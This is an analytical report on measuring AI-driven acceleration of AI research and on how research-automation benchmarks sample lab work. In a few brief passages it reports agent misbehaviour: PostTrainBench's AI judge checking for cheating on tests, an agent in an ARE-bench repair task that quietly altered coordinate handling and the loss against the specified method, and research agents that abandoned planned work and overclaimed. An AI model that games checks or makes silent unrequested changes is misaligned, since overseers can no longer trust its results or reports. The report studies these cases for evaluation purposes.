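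METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the current acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes roughly 80% of it to the use of AI, though METR says this figure is very uncertain. Anthropic told METR that most of the help came from AI assisting people, not from agents working alone. According to Sam McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat, METR doesn't think AI can yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

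Staff reported far larger gains. In informal Slack polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort and because individual gains don't add up to the same gain for the company. The share of the company's work that sped up is unknown, but if about 55% became 12 times faster and the rest stayed the same, Amdahl's law implies that the work as a whole would be only about twice as fast.

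METR's estimate is also higher than Anthropic's public ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said the company had plausibly exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

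The disagreement with Anthropic's September figures is smaller than it looks. According to thezvi, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released that month, gave a speedup of at least 1.5, which is consistent with 2. The documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. Infobae explains that METR got 1.9 because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The September automation index doesn't measure speedup, since Claude could lead 26% of the work without making the company any particular amount faster.

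METR's figure might be too high for two main reasons. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and models may be improving more slowly at messier work. Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, which would make its recent progress look faster by comparison. On the other hand, METR notes that further automation could speed up progress even more.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The benchmark trend is still public, so outsiders have stronger evidence for the acceleration than for the claim that AI caused most of it.

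### Why a fixed task list ages

AI changes which tasks people do as well as how long each one takes, which makes it harder to measure progress with a fixed list of tasks. Suppose an engineer used to run ten experiments a week, at four hours each, and never made dashboards because each would have taken her ten hours. With AI, each experiment takes two hours, and she spends the 20 hours she saves making 20 dashboards.

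AI has made her twice as fast at her old list of tasks, which now takes 20 hours instead of 40. Her new list takes 40 hours and would have taken 240 without AI, so by that measure she is six times as fast. But she still runs only ten experiments, and the dashboards may not be worth much.

The choice of task list also affects the measured level of automation. If AI leads the work on the dashboards but not on the experiments, it leads none of the tasks on the old list and two-thirds of those on the new one. Anthropic drew the tasks for its index from July's records, so the list can include work that nobody was doing in February, and it omits any new kinds of work that staff have taken on since July.

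A survey that METR ran between February and April 2026 suggests that this effect is large. METR asked 349 technical workers, mostly outside the frontier labs, how AI had changed their speed and the value of their work. The median answer was 3× for speed but between 1.4× and 2× for value, depending on the wording of the question. METR had expected a gap, because people take on less valuable tasks once AI makes them quick to do. Both answers may be too high, since participants in an earlier METR study overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average.

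In a March 2026 poll, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff to compare their output with Mythos Preview to their output without AI, counting only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much with Mythos Preview, though The Anthropic Institute expects that the true gain was somewhat lower.

An experiment can avoid the problem by giving everyone the same task. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8. The pilot didn't compare either model with working without AI. The organisers also chose the task and the measure of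 success, so the pilot couldn't measure how much a better model helps people decide what to work on.

For work inside a lab, Anthropic could keep its July list, draw up a new one each year, and rate both. The old list would show how far AI had taken over familiar work, and the new one what staff were doing instead.

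## Where benchmark tasks come from

Benchmark designers have no detailed public record of a lab's work to sample from, so they start with material they can get, such as old competitions or published papers. Work that doesn't appear in this material can't be included in the benchmark, however carefully the designers choose tasks.

### Kaggle competitions

Kaggle is a website that hosts machine learning competitions. The organiser supplies a dataset and a prediction problem, and entrants compete for the best score. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark *MLE-bench* for OpenAI from finished Kaggle competitions. They started with 5,673 and excluded the "community" ones, which get less rigorous checks. They screened the remaining 586 by hand and kept 75 for the benchmark and seven for developing agents.

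One of the 75 competitions uses purchase records from the clothing company H&M, and the agent has to predict what customers will buy in the coming week. Kaggle often keeps the original test answers private, so the benchmark holds back the last 7 of the 733 days of training data as a new test. The agent submits a file of predictions, and a program checks whether its score would have won a medal on the original leaderboard. In a competition with at least 1,000 teams, a medal requires finishing in the top 10%.

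MLE-bench's design is now dated. The best agent in the 2024 tests won medals in 16.9% of the 75 competitions. *The FM Agent* (2025) reports the top leaderboard result in 33 of them, but the paper is a year old and comes from the agent's developer.

### Published papers

Three benchmarks take their tasks from published papers. CORE-Bench requires the agent to run the code released with a paper, PaperBench requires it to write the code itself, and ResearchGym requires it to improve on earlier methods.

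*CORE-Bench* (2024) draws its tasks from CodeOcean, a site where researchers share code and data in packages called capsules. Its designers filtered 5,090 capsules down to 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine, and made 270 tasks from them. In the easiest version of a task, the agent can see the code's output. In the hardest, it has to install the right software with only a README file as a guide, run the analysis, and answer questions about the results.

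This too is a historical design. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) treats CORE-Bench as saturated, meaning agents score too close to the maximum for the benchmark to distinguish between them. It describes a corrected version, a new set of tasks, and examples of flawed questions. In one, an agent could guess a label from the colour of a line because the plotting software assigns colours in a fixed order.

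*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) had agents reproduce 20 papers that the machine learning conference ICML had chosen for special presentation in 2024. The agents weren't allowed to use the authors' code. The rubric for one paper, which proposes a reinforcement learning method called functional reward encodings, has 437 pass-or-fail criteria. One specifies how the program should sort rewards into 32 bins. Of all the criteria, 306 are about whether the code looks correct, 124 about whether it ran, and only 7 about whether the results match the paper's.

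An AI model marks each criterion, and the score is a weighted average. Suppose a simplified rubric gives the code a weight of 3 and the results a weight of 1. An agent that writes two-thirds of the code correctly but matches none of the results scores (3 × 2/3 + 1 × 0) / 4, or 50%. Partial credit helps distinguish weak agents from one another, but a score of 50% doesn't mean that the agent reproduced half of the findings. The best agent in the main tests scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, the best of three attempts by people who had, or were studying for, a machine learning PhD reached 41.4% after 48 hours. These results date from April 2025, so they are a poor guide to current agents.

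*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) requires an agent to come up with its own method. The researchers started with 1,387 papers that leading conferences had highlighted in 2025, used a language model and simple rules to cut these to 90, and chose five by hand. From each paper's code they removed the new method but kept the data, the older methods and the scoring program. One task is to find a better way of splitting text about materials science into tokens. The agent has 12 hours and $10 of model use to improve results on 12 sub-tasks, such as recognising the names of things in a text. An agent based on GPT-5 improved on the older methods in only 1 of 15 runs, though in that run it also beat the paper's own method.

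### Research code

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) has 18 tasks built from code that researchers had already published. The tasks cover ten areas, including privacy, fairness and continual learning. Each task starts with working code for a well-known method, which the agent tries to improve.

One task in an earlier version uses pictures of handwritten digits whose colours are a misleading clue to the right answer. A model trained in the usual way learns to rely on colour, then fails on pictures where the clue no longer holds. The agent must change the training method so that the model does better on those pictures. Zou and colleagues provide working code partly because researchers usually build on existing code, and partly so that programming mistakes don't cause a good idea to fail.

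### Problems written by experts

Designers can also write the problems themselves. They then draw on whatever they know about and think important, which is harder to describe than an archive.

RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, has seven such problems in research engineering. Garikaparthi and colleagues list it as needing 8 to 32 hours per task and 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, as much as eight large GPUs have. On most of the tasks, the agent can check its progress with a scoring function. Starace and colleagues argue that no such function could capture the full scope of research work, which is one reason they wrote rubrics. In METR's 2024 tests, agents did better than human experts at first but fell behind when both had more time. Agents can now work productively for much longer, so this result is also mainly of historical interest.

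Two designs from 2026 are closer to how developers make language models. PostTrainBench, by Rank and colleagues, combines four base models with seven tests. In one task, the agent must find its own training data and train a model to solve school maths problems. An AI judge looks for cheating, and an agent caught cheating gets only the untrained model's score. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports an overall score of about 33% for Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 23.2% for the best agent Rank and colleagues tested.

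Singularity-Bench, from November 2026, has one task for each of six layers of development: pre-training, mid-training, post-training, inference (running a finished model for users), the agent program, and cluster orchestration. In the inference task, the agent gets a slow server for a model with 320 billion parameters and has 12 hours to build a fast one. The evaluation program replays recorded coding-agent sessions, 16 at a time, and calculates what the server would earn at fixed prices. The model must keep at least 95% of its accuracy on a maths test, so the agent can't sacrifice much accuracy for speed. Zhou and colleagues report that SGLang, an established serving program, would earn $8.18 per GPU-hour and Claude Opus 5.5's server would earn $11.52. Six of the 11 agents scored zero.

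The overall score is the average of six ratios, each comparing the agent with a human-built reference. Opus 5.5 scored 1.25, but this depends heavily on mid-training, where its ratio was 1.82. The other five ratios average 1.14.

| Benchmark | Source | Tasks | Hardware | Time limit | Starting materials | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench (2024, historical) | Kaggle competitions | 75 | 1 GPU | 24 hours | Description and data | Medals on the human leaderboard |
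| CORE-Bench (2024, historical) | Papers with shared code | 270 | 16 GB of GPU memory | 2 hours | The paper's code and data | Answers about the results |
| RE-Bench (2024, historical) | Experts | 7 | 640 GB of GPU memory | 8–32 hours | Problem and, usually, a scoring function | Performance, compared with experts |
| PaperBench (2025) | ICML papers | 20 | 1 GPU | 12 hours in OpenAI's tests | Paper and authors' clarifications | Rubric marked by an AI model |
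| ResearchGym (2026) | Highlighted conference papers | 5 | 1 GPU | 12–24 hours | Code without the new method | The paper's own measures |
| FML-bench (2026) | Public research code | 18 | 1 GPU | 100 experiments | Working code | Improvement on hidden test data |
| PostTrainBench (2026) | Experts | 28 combinations of model and test | 1 GPU | 10 hours | Base model | The trained model's test score |
| Singularity-Bench (2026) | Experts | 6 | 1–16 GPUs | 4–12 hours | Minimal code | Ratio to a human-built reference |

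Early agents often used much less than the hardware and time limits allowed. In PaperBench, the programs that agents submitted could run for 12 hours but finished in 5.5 minutes on average. On MLE-bench, GPT-4o won about as many medals without a GPU as with one.

### How filters remove work

Designers keep very little of what they start with. MLE-bench contains 1.3% of the competitions in its frame, CORE-Bench uses 1.8% of its capsules, and ResearchGym uses 0.4% of its papers. The designers mostly apply the same few filters:

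| A task must be | Example | Work this removes |
|---|---|---|
| Public | ResearchGym excludes papers without public code or data | Projects that labs keep secret |
| Legally shareable | MLE-bench excludes datasets whose licences forbid this use | Work on users' private data or on purchased data |
| Self-contained | PaperBench excludes papers that need new data from people | Recruiting annotators and relying on other teams |
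| Affordable | PaperBench excludes training spread over several machines | Large training runs and the failures that come with them |
| Quick to score | MLE-bench accepts only a file of predictions | Work that people must judge, or whose value appears months later |
| Solved by a known reference | ResearchGym uses papers whose reported scores its team could reproduce | Open problems and dead ends |

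There are good reasons for all of these filters. Other researchers can't check a result if they can't get the data or afford the computing. One attempt at every task in MLE-bench takes 1,800 GPU-hours, and one pre-training run the size of Beam's would take over 2,000 times as many. A fast, objective score also avoids some of the time, expense and error of using judges. Starace and colleagues found that an expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt at a paper. Their AI judge costs about $66 per attempt but is less accurate than an expert.

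A known reference lets designers compare agents with people, but what counts as "human performance" varies between benchmarks. MLE-bench uses the scores of people who often had weeks or months to compete, though with older tools than the agents have. PaperBench uses the work of eight people hired for the purpose. Singularity-Bench uses existing software or a published recipe, so beating its reference doesn't show that an agent can outperform a person given the same 12 hours.

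Filters can also conflict. If a task is public and someone has solved it, the solution may be in a model's training data. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues found no sign that this had raised GPT-4o's scores, but warned that it could raise those of future models. Garikaparthi and colleagues chose papers from 2025 because these were probably too recent to be in the tested models' training data. That advantage disappears once developers train new models on later data.

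Some filters are matters of taste. ResearchGym provides the necessary software already installed, so that a missing library doesn't stop an agent from showing its research ability. In the hardest version of CORE-Bench, installing the software is part of the test, and conflicts between versions were once among the most common reasons agents failed. An agent could therefore do well on one benchmark and badly on the other.

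The newest benchmarks relax a few of these filters. PostTrainBench lets the agent search the internet for data, and Singularity-Bench's cluster task uses 16 GPUs on four machines. But that task is about serving finished models to users, so it still doesn't test training across machines.

### Three separate biases

The frames and filters together favour some kinds of work over others, in three ways that call for different remedies.

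One bias favors academic papers over industrial work. Starace and colleagues needed authors' help to write accurate rubrics, so they excluded a paper if at least 75% of its authors had affiliations that made them unlikely to cooperate, such as jobs at commercial labs. Even after this filter, only 20 of the 42 authors they approached agreed to help. Four of the 20 papers are in ICML's category for large language models.

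Kaggle's problems often come from companies, but rarely from ones that build frontier models. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues say that the 75 problems they chose reflect core skills that engineers at frontier labs use every day, and at least two engineers from leading AI companies screened each one. This is reasonable evidence that the tasks are relevant, but not that they are representative, because the engineers could choose only from what was on Kaggle.

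Another bias favours finished successes over failed or routine work. Conferences highlight papers whose methods worked, and researchers don't write papers about routine work such as restarting a failed job. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises CORE-Bench for using CodeOcean, since projects there are already likely to be reproducible. In some fields, more than half of computational results can't be reproduced even with the original data and code. Zou and colleagues also looked for methods with plenty of room for improvement, which helps them tell agents apart but leaves out mature problems on which most new ideas fail.

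This bias towards ideas that worked can hide an important difference between agents, which is how quickly they abandon ideas that don't work. Suppose that a lab has ten ideas, only one of which works, and that a full test of each takes 12 hours. One agent always completes the test, while another recognises after two hours that an idea won't work and stops. The first needs 120 hours for all ten ideas and the second needs 30. On a benchmark that contains only the idea that worked, both take 12 hours and get the same score.

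The last bias is towards problems that someone has already defined. A lab could correct the other two by releasing tasks based on its own failed experiments, but the agent would still receive a clear question and a measure of success. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues concede that real AI research may start without a clear problem, and that working out which data and measure to use is part of the job.

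A benchmark can include some of this work if its designers hide part of the problem. In Singularity-Bench's mid-training task, the agent chooses from far more text than it can use, and the trained model then goes through a fixed stage of reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues don't tell the agent which tests will measure the result, so it has to write its own. Opus 5.5's tests showed that its model wrote complete programs when asked for a single function. Opus 5.5 added training examples in the right format, and its model's final score was well above that of the published recipe. Zhou and colleagues had still decided that the model needed improving and that test accuracy was the goal, but Opus 5.5 found the formatting fault without being told about it.

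## Benchmark tasks set against the work

The rows of the table below are broad kinds of work at a frontier lab, and the columns are families of benchmarks. A more detailed version could use the sixty-odd tasks on Epoch AI's list, which Envisioning summarises under six headings: Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. "Sampled" means at least one benchmark in the family makes the work a main part of a scored task. "Partly" means a task includes a small or simplified piece of the work. The marks are judgements based on the benchmarks' published designs, and another reader could reasonably change several.

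| Kind of work | Kaggle competitions | Papers and research code | Problems written by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and running small experiments | Sampled: agents train and compare models | Sampled: agents rerun, rebuild or improve published methods | Sampled: agents train or tune small models |
| Preparing pre-training data | Partly: agents process data but don't collect it | Absent: tasks use existing datasets | Partly: in one task, agents choose from a large supply of text |
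| Building environments and graders | Absent: the organiser supplies the problem and the score | Absent: the designers supply both | Absent: the designers supply both |
| Writing distributed training software | Absent: one GPU | Absent: one GPU | Partly: agents write it for four GPUs |
| Operating clusters and supervising large runs | Absent: one GPU | Absent: one GPU | Partly: one task covers 16 GPUs, but for serving models |
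| Building evaluations | Partly: agents can test their own models | Partly: agents rebuild a paper's tests | Partly: one task hides its tests, so agents write their own |
| Choosing experiments | Partly: agents choose methods but not problems | Partly: agents choose methods but not problems | Partly: agents divide a fixed budget among their own experiments |
| Coordinating teams | Absent: no colleagues | Absent: no colleagues | Absent: no colleagues |

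All three benchmark families include small experiments, but none includes coordination or building environments. The expert-written problems cover the most rows, mainly because of Singularity-Bench. As recently as 2025, Zou and colleagues wrote that most benchmarks resembled Kaggle competitions and emphasised engineering.

A benchmark can come close to a kind of work without including it. In the post-training task by Zhou and colleagues, the agent has 12 hours and four GPUs to build software that trains a coding model by reinforcement learning. It has to decide how to split the GPUs between generating attempts and training on them, as an infrastructure engineer would. But Zhou and colleagues supply all 655 training tasks and their graders, so the agent doesn't have to look for the false passes and false failures that environment builders deal with.

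Benchmark designers also publish comparison tables, and they tend to choose criteria that suit their own work. Zhou and colleagues compare Singularity-Bench with 12 other benchmarks on four criteria, and only Singularity-Bench gets full marks on all four. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compares its own benchmark with 23 others on four different criteria, and again only its own gets full marks on all four. The marks these papers give to other benchmarks are more informative than the marks they give to their own. Zhou and colleagues rate RE-Bench as only partly realistic and as covering only part of AI development. Lin and colleagues find no evidence that RE-Bench's tasks come from real requests or start from unfinished projects.

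### Working conditions

A task can be the right kind of work and still be much easier than the real thing.

| Condition | Benchmark tasks | Work at a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Size of codebase | Often a short script or one project's files | About 40,000 lines in the main parts of ByteDance's recovery system alone |
| Number of chips | Usually 1 to 16 GPUs | 6,144 for Beam's pre-training, about 16,000 for Llama 3 405B |
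| Delay before feedback | Minutes to hours | Weeks for a pre-training run, and sometimes days to find a faulty machine |
| Clarity of the goal | Usually one score, set in advance | Aims that can conflict: the K2 Team chose the data mixture that did worst in its small tests |
| Shared resources | A budget for one agent | A backlog of experiments waiting for the same chips |
| Cost of an error | A lower score | 46,080 GPU-hours for the restart and debugging of SmolLM3 |

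Labs also run small experiments on a few chips, and benchmark conditions are fairly similar to those. They differ most from the conditions of operations work, where the difficulty comes from the number of machines and the cost of stopping them.

Staff also usually start work in the middle of a project, and Lin and colleagues designed tasks to reflect this. They made 75 tasks from recordings of researchers using AI agents on their own projects, with each task starting at a real request. The agent gets the project's files as they stood at that moment, including failed attempts and outdated drafts, and a summary of earlier requests that still apply. The designers score the result with a checklist averaging about 16 items per task.

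One request was to repair a training program. In two attempts, the agent got training running again, so a grader that checked only whether training ran would have passed both. One attempt passed all 20 checks, but the other passed only 16 because the agent had also changed how the program handled coordinates and calculated part of the loss, contrary to the paper the project was following.

Three models each completed about 69% of tasks when the checklist covered only the requested output and general good practice. When it also covered earlier decisions and the existing files, they completed 40.0%, 31.6% and 28.4%. Part of this drop comes from the checklist being longer, since a task counts as complete only if every item passes. An agent that passes each item 96% of the time, independently, would complete 69% of tasks with nine items but 52% of tasks with 16. But the three models scored almost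 the same on the shorter checklist and up to 12 points apart on the full one, so the extra items probably test something that the others don't.

### How the weights change the score

Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of experiment coding tasks, 40% of operations tasks, and 30% of tasks that involve deciding and coordinating. Its success rate would be higher on a benchmark made up mostly of experiment coding than on the job, which is divided more evenly among the three.

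| Kind of work | Agent's success rate | Weight in the benchmark | Weight in the job |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Experiment code | 90% | 80% | 30% |
| Operations | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Deciding and coordinating | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| **Weighted average** | | **79%** | **52%** |

The same agent scores 79% with the benchmark's weights (0.8 × 90 + 0.1 × 40 + 0.1 × 30) but 52% with the job's weights (0.3 × 90 + 0.4 × 40 + 0.3 × 30).

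The weights can also reverse a ranking. A second agent that succeeds on 70% of experiment code, 70% of operations, and 50% of deciding and coordinating would score 68% on the benchmark, 11 points below the first agent. With the job's weights, it would score 64%, 12 points above the first agent.

These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the labs knows the real weights. With no information about the weights, the first agent's result for the job could be anywhere from 30% to 90%. Knowing that experiment code made up between 20% and 60% of the job would narrow the range only to 42% to 70%. A benchmark that left out operations and coordination would give 90%, and its users couldn't correct this by reweighting because they would have no success rates for the missing work.

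A narrower claim about the score is safer. *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) recommends that designers state which activity a task represents, under what conditions they tested it, and what product they scored. A high score on SWE-bench, for example, supports the claim that an agent can write a patch that passes the tests, given a description of the problem and a copy of the code. It isn't evidence that the agent can clarify what users need, review code or plan a release. By the same standard, a high score on PostTrainBench would show that an agent can improve a small model on a named test within ten hours on one GPU, but not that it can do a post-training team's job.

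### Agent benchmarks and the US labour market

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares benchmarks with real work on a much larger scale. It covers 43 agent benchmarks, including MLE-bench and CORE-Bench, with 72,342 tasks in total. GPT-5 matched each task in a sample of 10,288 to job families and skills in O\*NET. In a check of 90 tasks, two people and the model agreed about 90% of the time.

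The benchmarks were heavily concentrated in computer and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management accounted for 1.4% of the benchmark examples, though Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work is digital. They conclude that designers favour work that is convenient to test, with clear instructions and results that are easy to verify.

This supports the general worry about sampling, but the study can't settle the question for frontier labs, because nearly all of a lab's technical work belongs to the computer and mathematical family. A benchmark of only small experiments could therefore look much like one that also covered data, clusters and training software.

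The study also measures coverage generously, counting a skill as covered if at least one task involves it. By this measure, MLE-bench covers 8 of 41 skills, CORE-Bench covers 2, and the 43 benchmarks together cover 35. Most examples involve only a few skills, such as getting information and working with computers. Benchmarks rarely test interaction with other people. This is the finding most relevant to labs, and it fits the empty bottom row of the coverage table.

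### Two research questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on problems that had no score to improve. The problems were the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to the machine learning conference NeurIPS but weren't yet public. One was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect a shift in the data given to a model for tables. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model use, rented GPUs and full internet access. It had to write a paper, which one of the original study's authors then reviewed as a conference submission.

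The agents did the research engineering without human help, except when the team had to patch a fault in the agent software. They ran hundreds of experiments, and one agent worked out why four rented GPU machines kept crashing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

Both reviewers still rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In the personas project, the agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it stopped after five hours, when the first method gave some positive results. In the other project, the agent gave up on six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no detector of that kind could work. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same weaknesses as the human reviewers, but the agents mostly responded by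 adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software and found similar faults, but both models are now behind the best available. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can succeed at the engineering and fail at the research, but Kirgis and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much of frontier development depends on open-ended questions like these, as opposed to improving a known measure.

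### Does narrow sampling matter?

Even if benchmarks sample mostly engineering, they could be defended on the grounds that engineering takes most of the time. Most of the participants in Owen's 2024 interviews held something close to this view. Owen described two sample tests. In one, an agent replaces a model's attention mechanism with a sparse one, then fine-tunes and evaluates the model. In the other, it fixes a bug in how operations run at the same time on a GPU. Six of the eight participants thought that AI able to do one or both kinds of work would have a substantial effect, such as automating at least half of their hours. One participant had spent at least a month implementing different forms of sparse attention.

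The sceptics thought real work was more open-ended. One said the hardest bugs produce wrong results without an error message.

Later evidence partly supports the majority. By Amdahl's law, staff would be twice as fast if AI took over half of each person's hours. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has also roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. The two figures may match by coincidence, because METR measured model progress, not staff hours. Still, AI can evidently make a large difference without being able to do the whole job.

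One of Owen's participants pointed out that neither sample test covered creating and curating datasets, and another suggested testing whether AI could look after training runs. Two stressed the importance of organising distributed training, but nobody proposed a concrete test for it.

Another defence is that skills transfer, so an agent that debugs small programs well may also be good at diagnosing a cluster. There is some evidence for this. Kirgis and colleagues' agent fixed crashes on its four rented machines, though that is a very small cluster. Claude also found the setting that was crashing tens of thousands of Anthropic's training jobs, but Anthropic chose to publicise that case.

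Coding skill seems to transfer less well to other parts of research. In Lin and colleagues' tests, Kimi K3 ranked third of seven models on coding tasks and last on writing, while Qwen3.8-Max ranked fourth overall and second on writing. Kirgis and colleagues' agents were also much better at running experiments than at deciding what the results meant for the project. No lab appears to have published a direct test of transfer, which would compare many models' benchmark scores with their success at operations and planning inside a lab.

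The remaining defence of benchmarks made of small tasks is that someone could divide a large job into such tasks and assign them to agents one by one, which requires agents to succeed at every task. On *EXP-Bench*, which has 461 tasks from 51 AI papers, agents in 2025 scored 20–35% on individual aspects of an experiment, such as its design or its code, but completed only 0.5% of whole experiments. An agent with a 27% chance of success at each of four independent steps would also complete all four about 0.5% of the time.

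Current agents are far more reliable, but small failure rates still compound over many steps. An agent that succeeds at each step 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake. If it can recognise every failure and retry that step once, the chance rises to 95%. Dividing the work therefore helps more when failures are easy to recognise, as when a program crashes, than when training runs normally but the agent has quietly changed the method, as in the repair that passed 16 of 20 checks. Someone also has to decide how to divide the job, which is part of the work that benchmarks sample least.

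### Tests built from a lab's own problems

Labs can fill some of these gaps by making tests from their own work. Anthropic, for example, tested Claude on 129 bad research choices. The test samples real research decisions, the kind that designers of public benchmarks mostly make before the agent starts.

A lab could extend the methods above by cutting recorded sessions at the point where a training run failed and restoring the files and logs, much as Lin and colleagues do with researchers' projects. It could also give agents the questions behind finished but unpublished projects and have the staff who did the work grade the answers. These problems wouldn't be on the internet, though a lab could still leak the answers to its models by training them on its own records.

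Outsiders can't easily check such tests because they can't see the problems, repeat the runs, or find out whether the lab left out cases that its model handled badly. Labs also decide which results to publish and where. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI advertised GPT-5.6 Sol's help in post-training a smaller model, which it said had saved researchers several weeks. OpenAI didn't mention this in the model's 81-page system card, the document that describes its testing and safety. The outside evaluators Anthropic plans to embed could examine internal tests without making the problems public, if they can also see the cases the company decided not to use.
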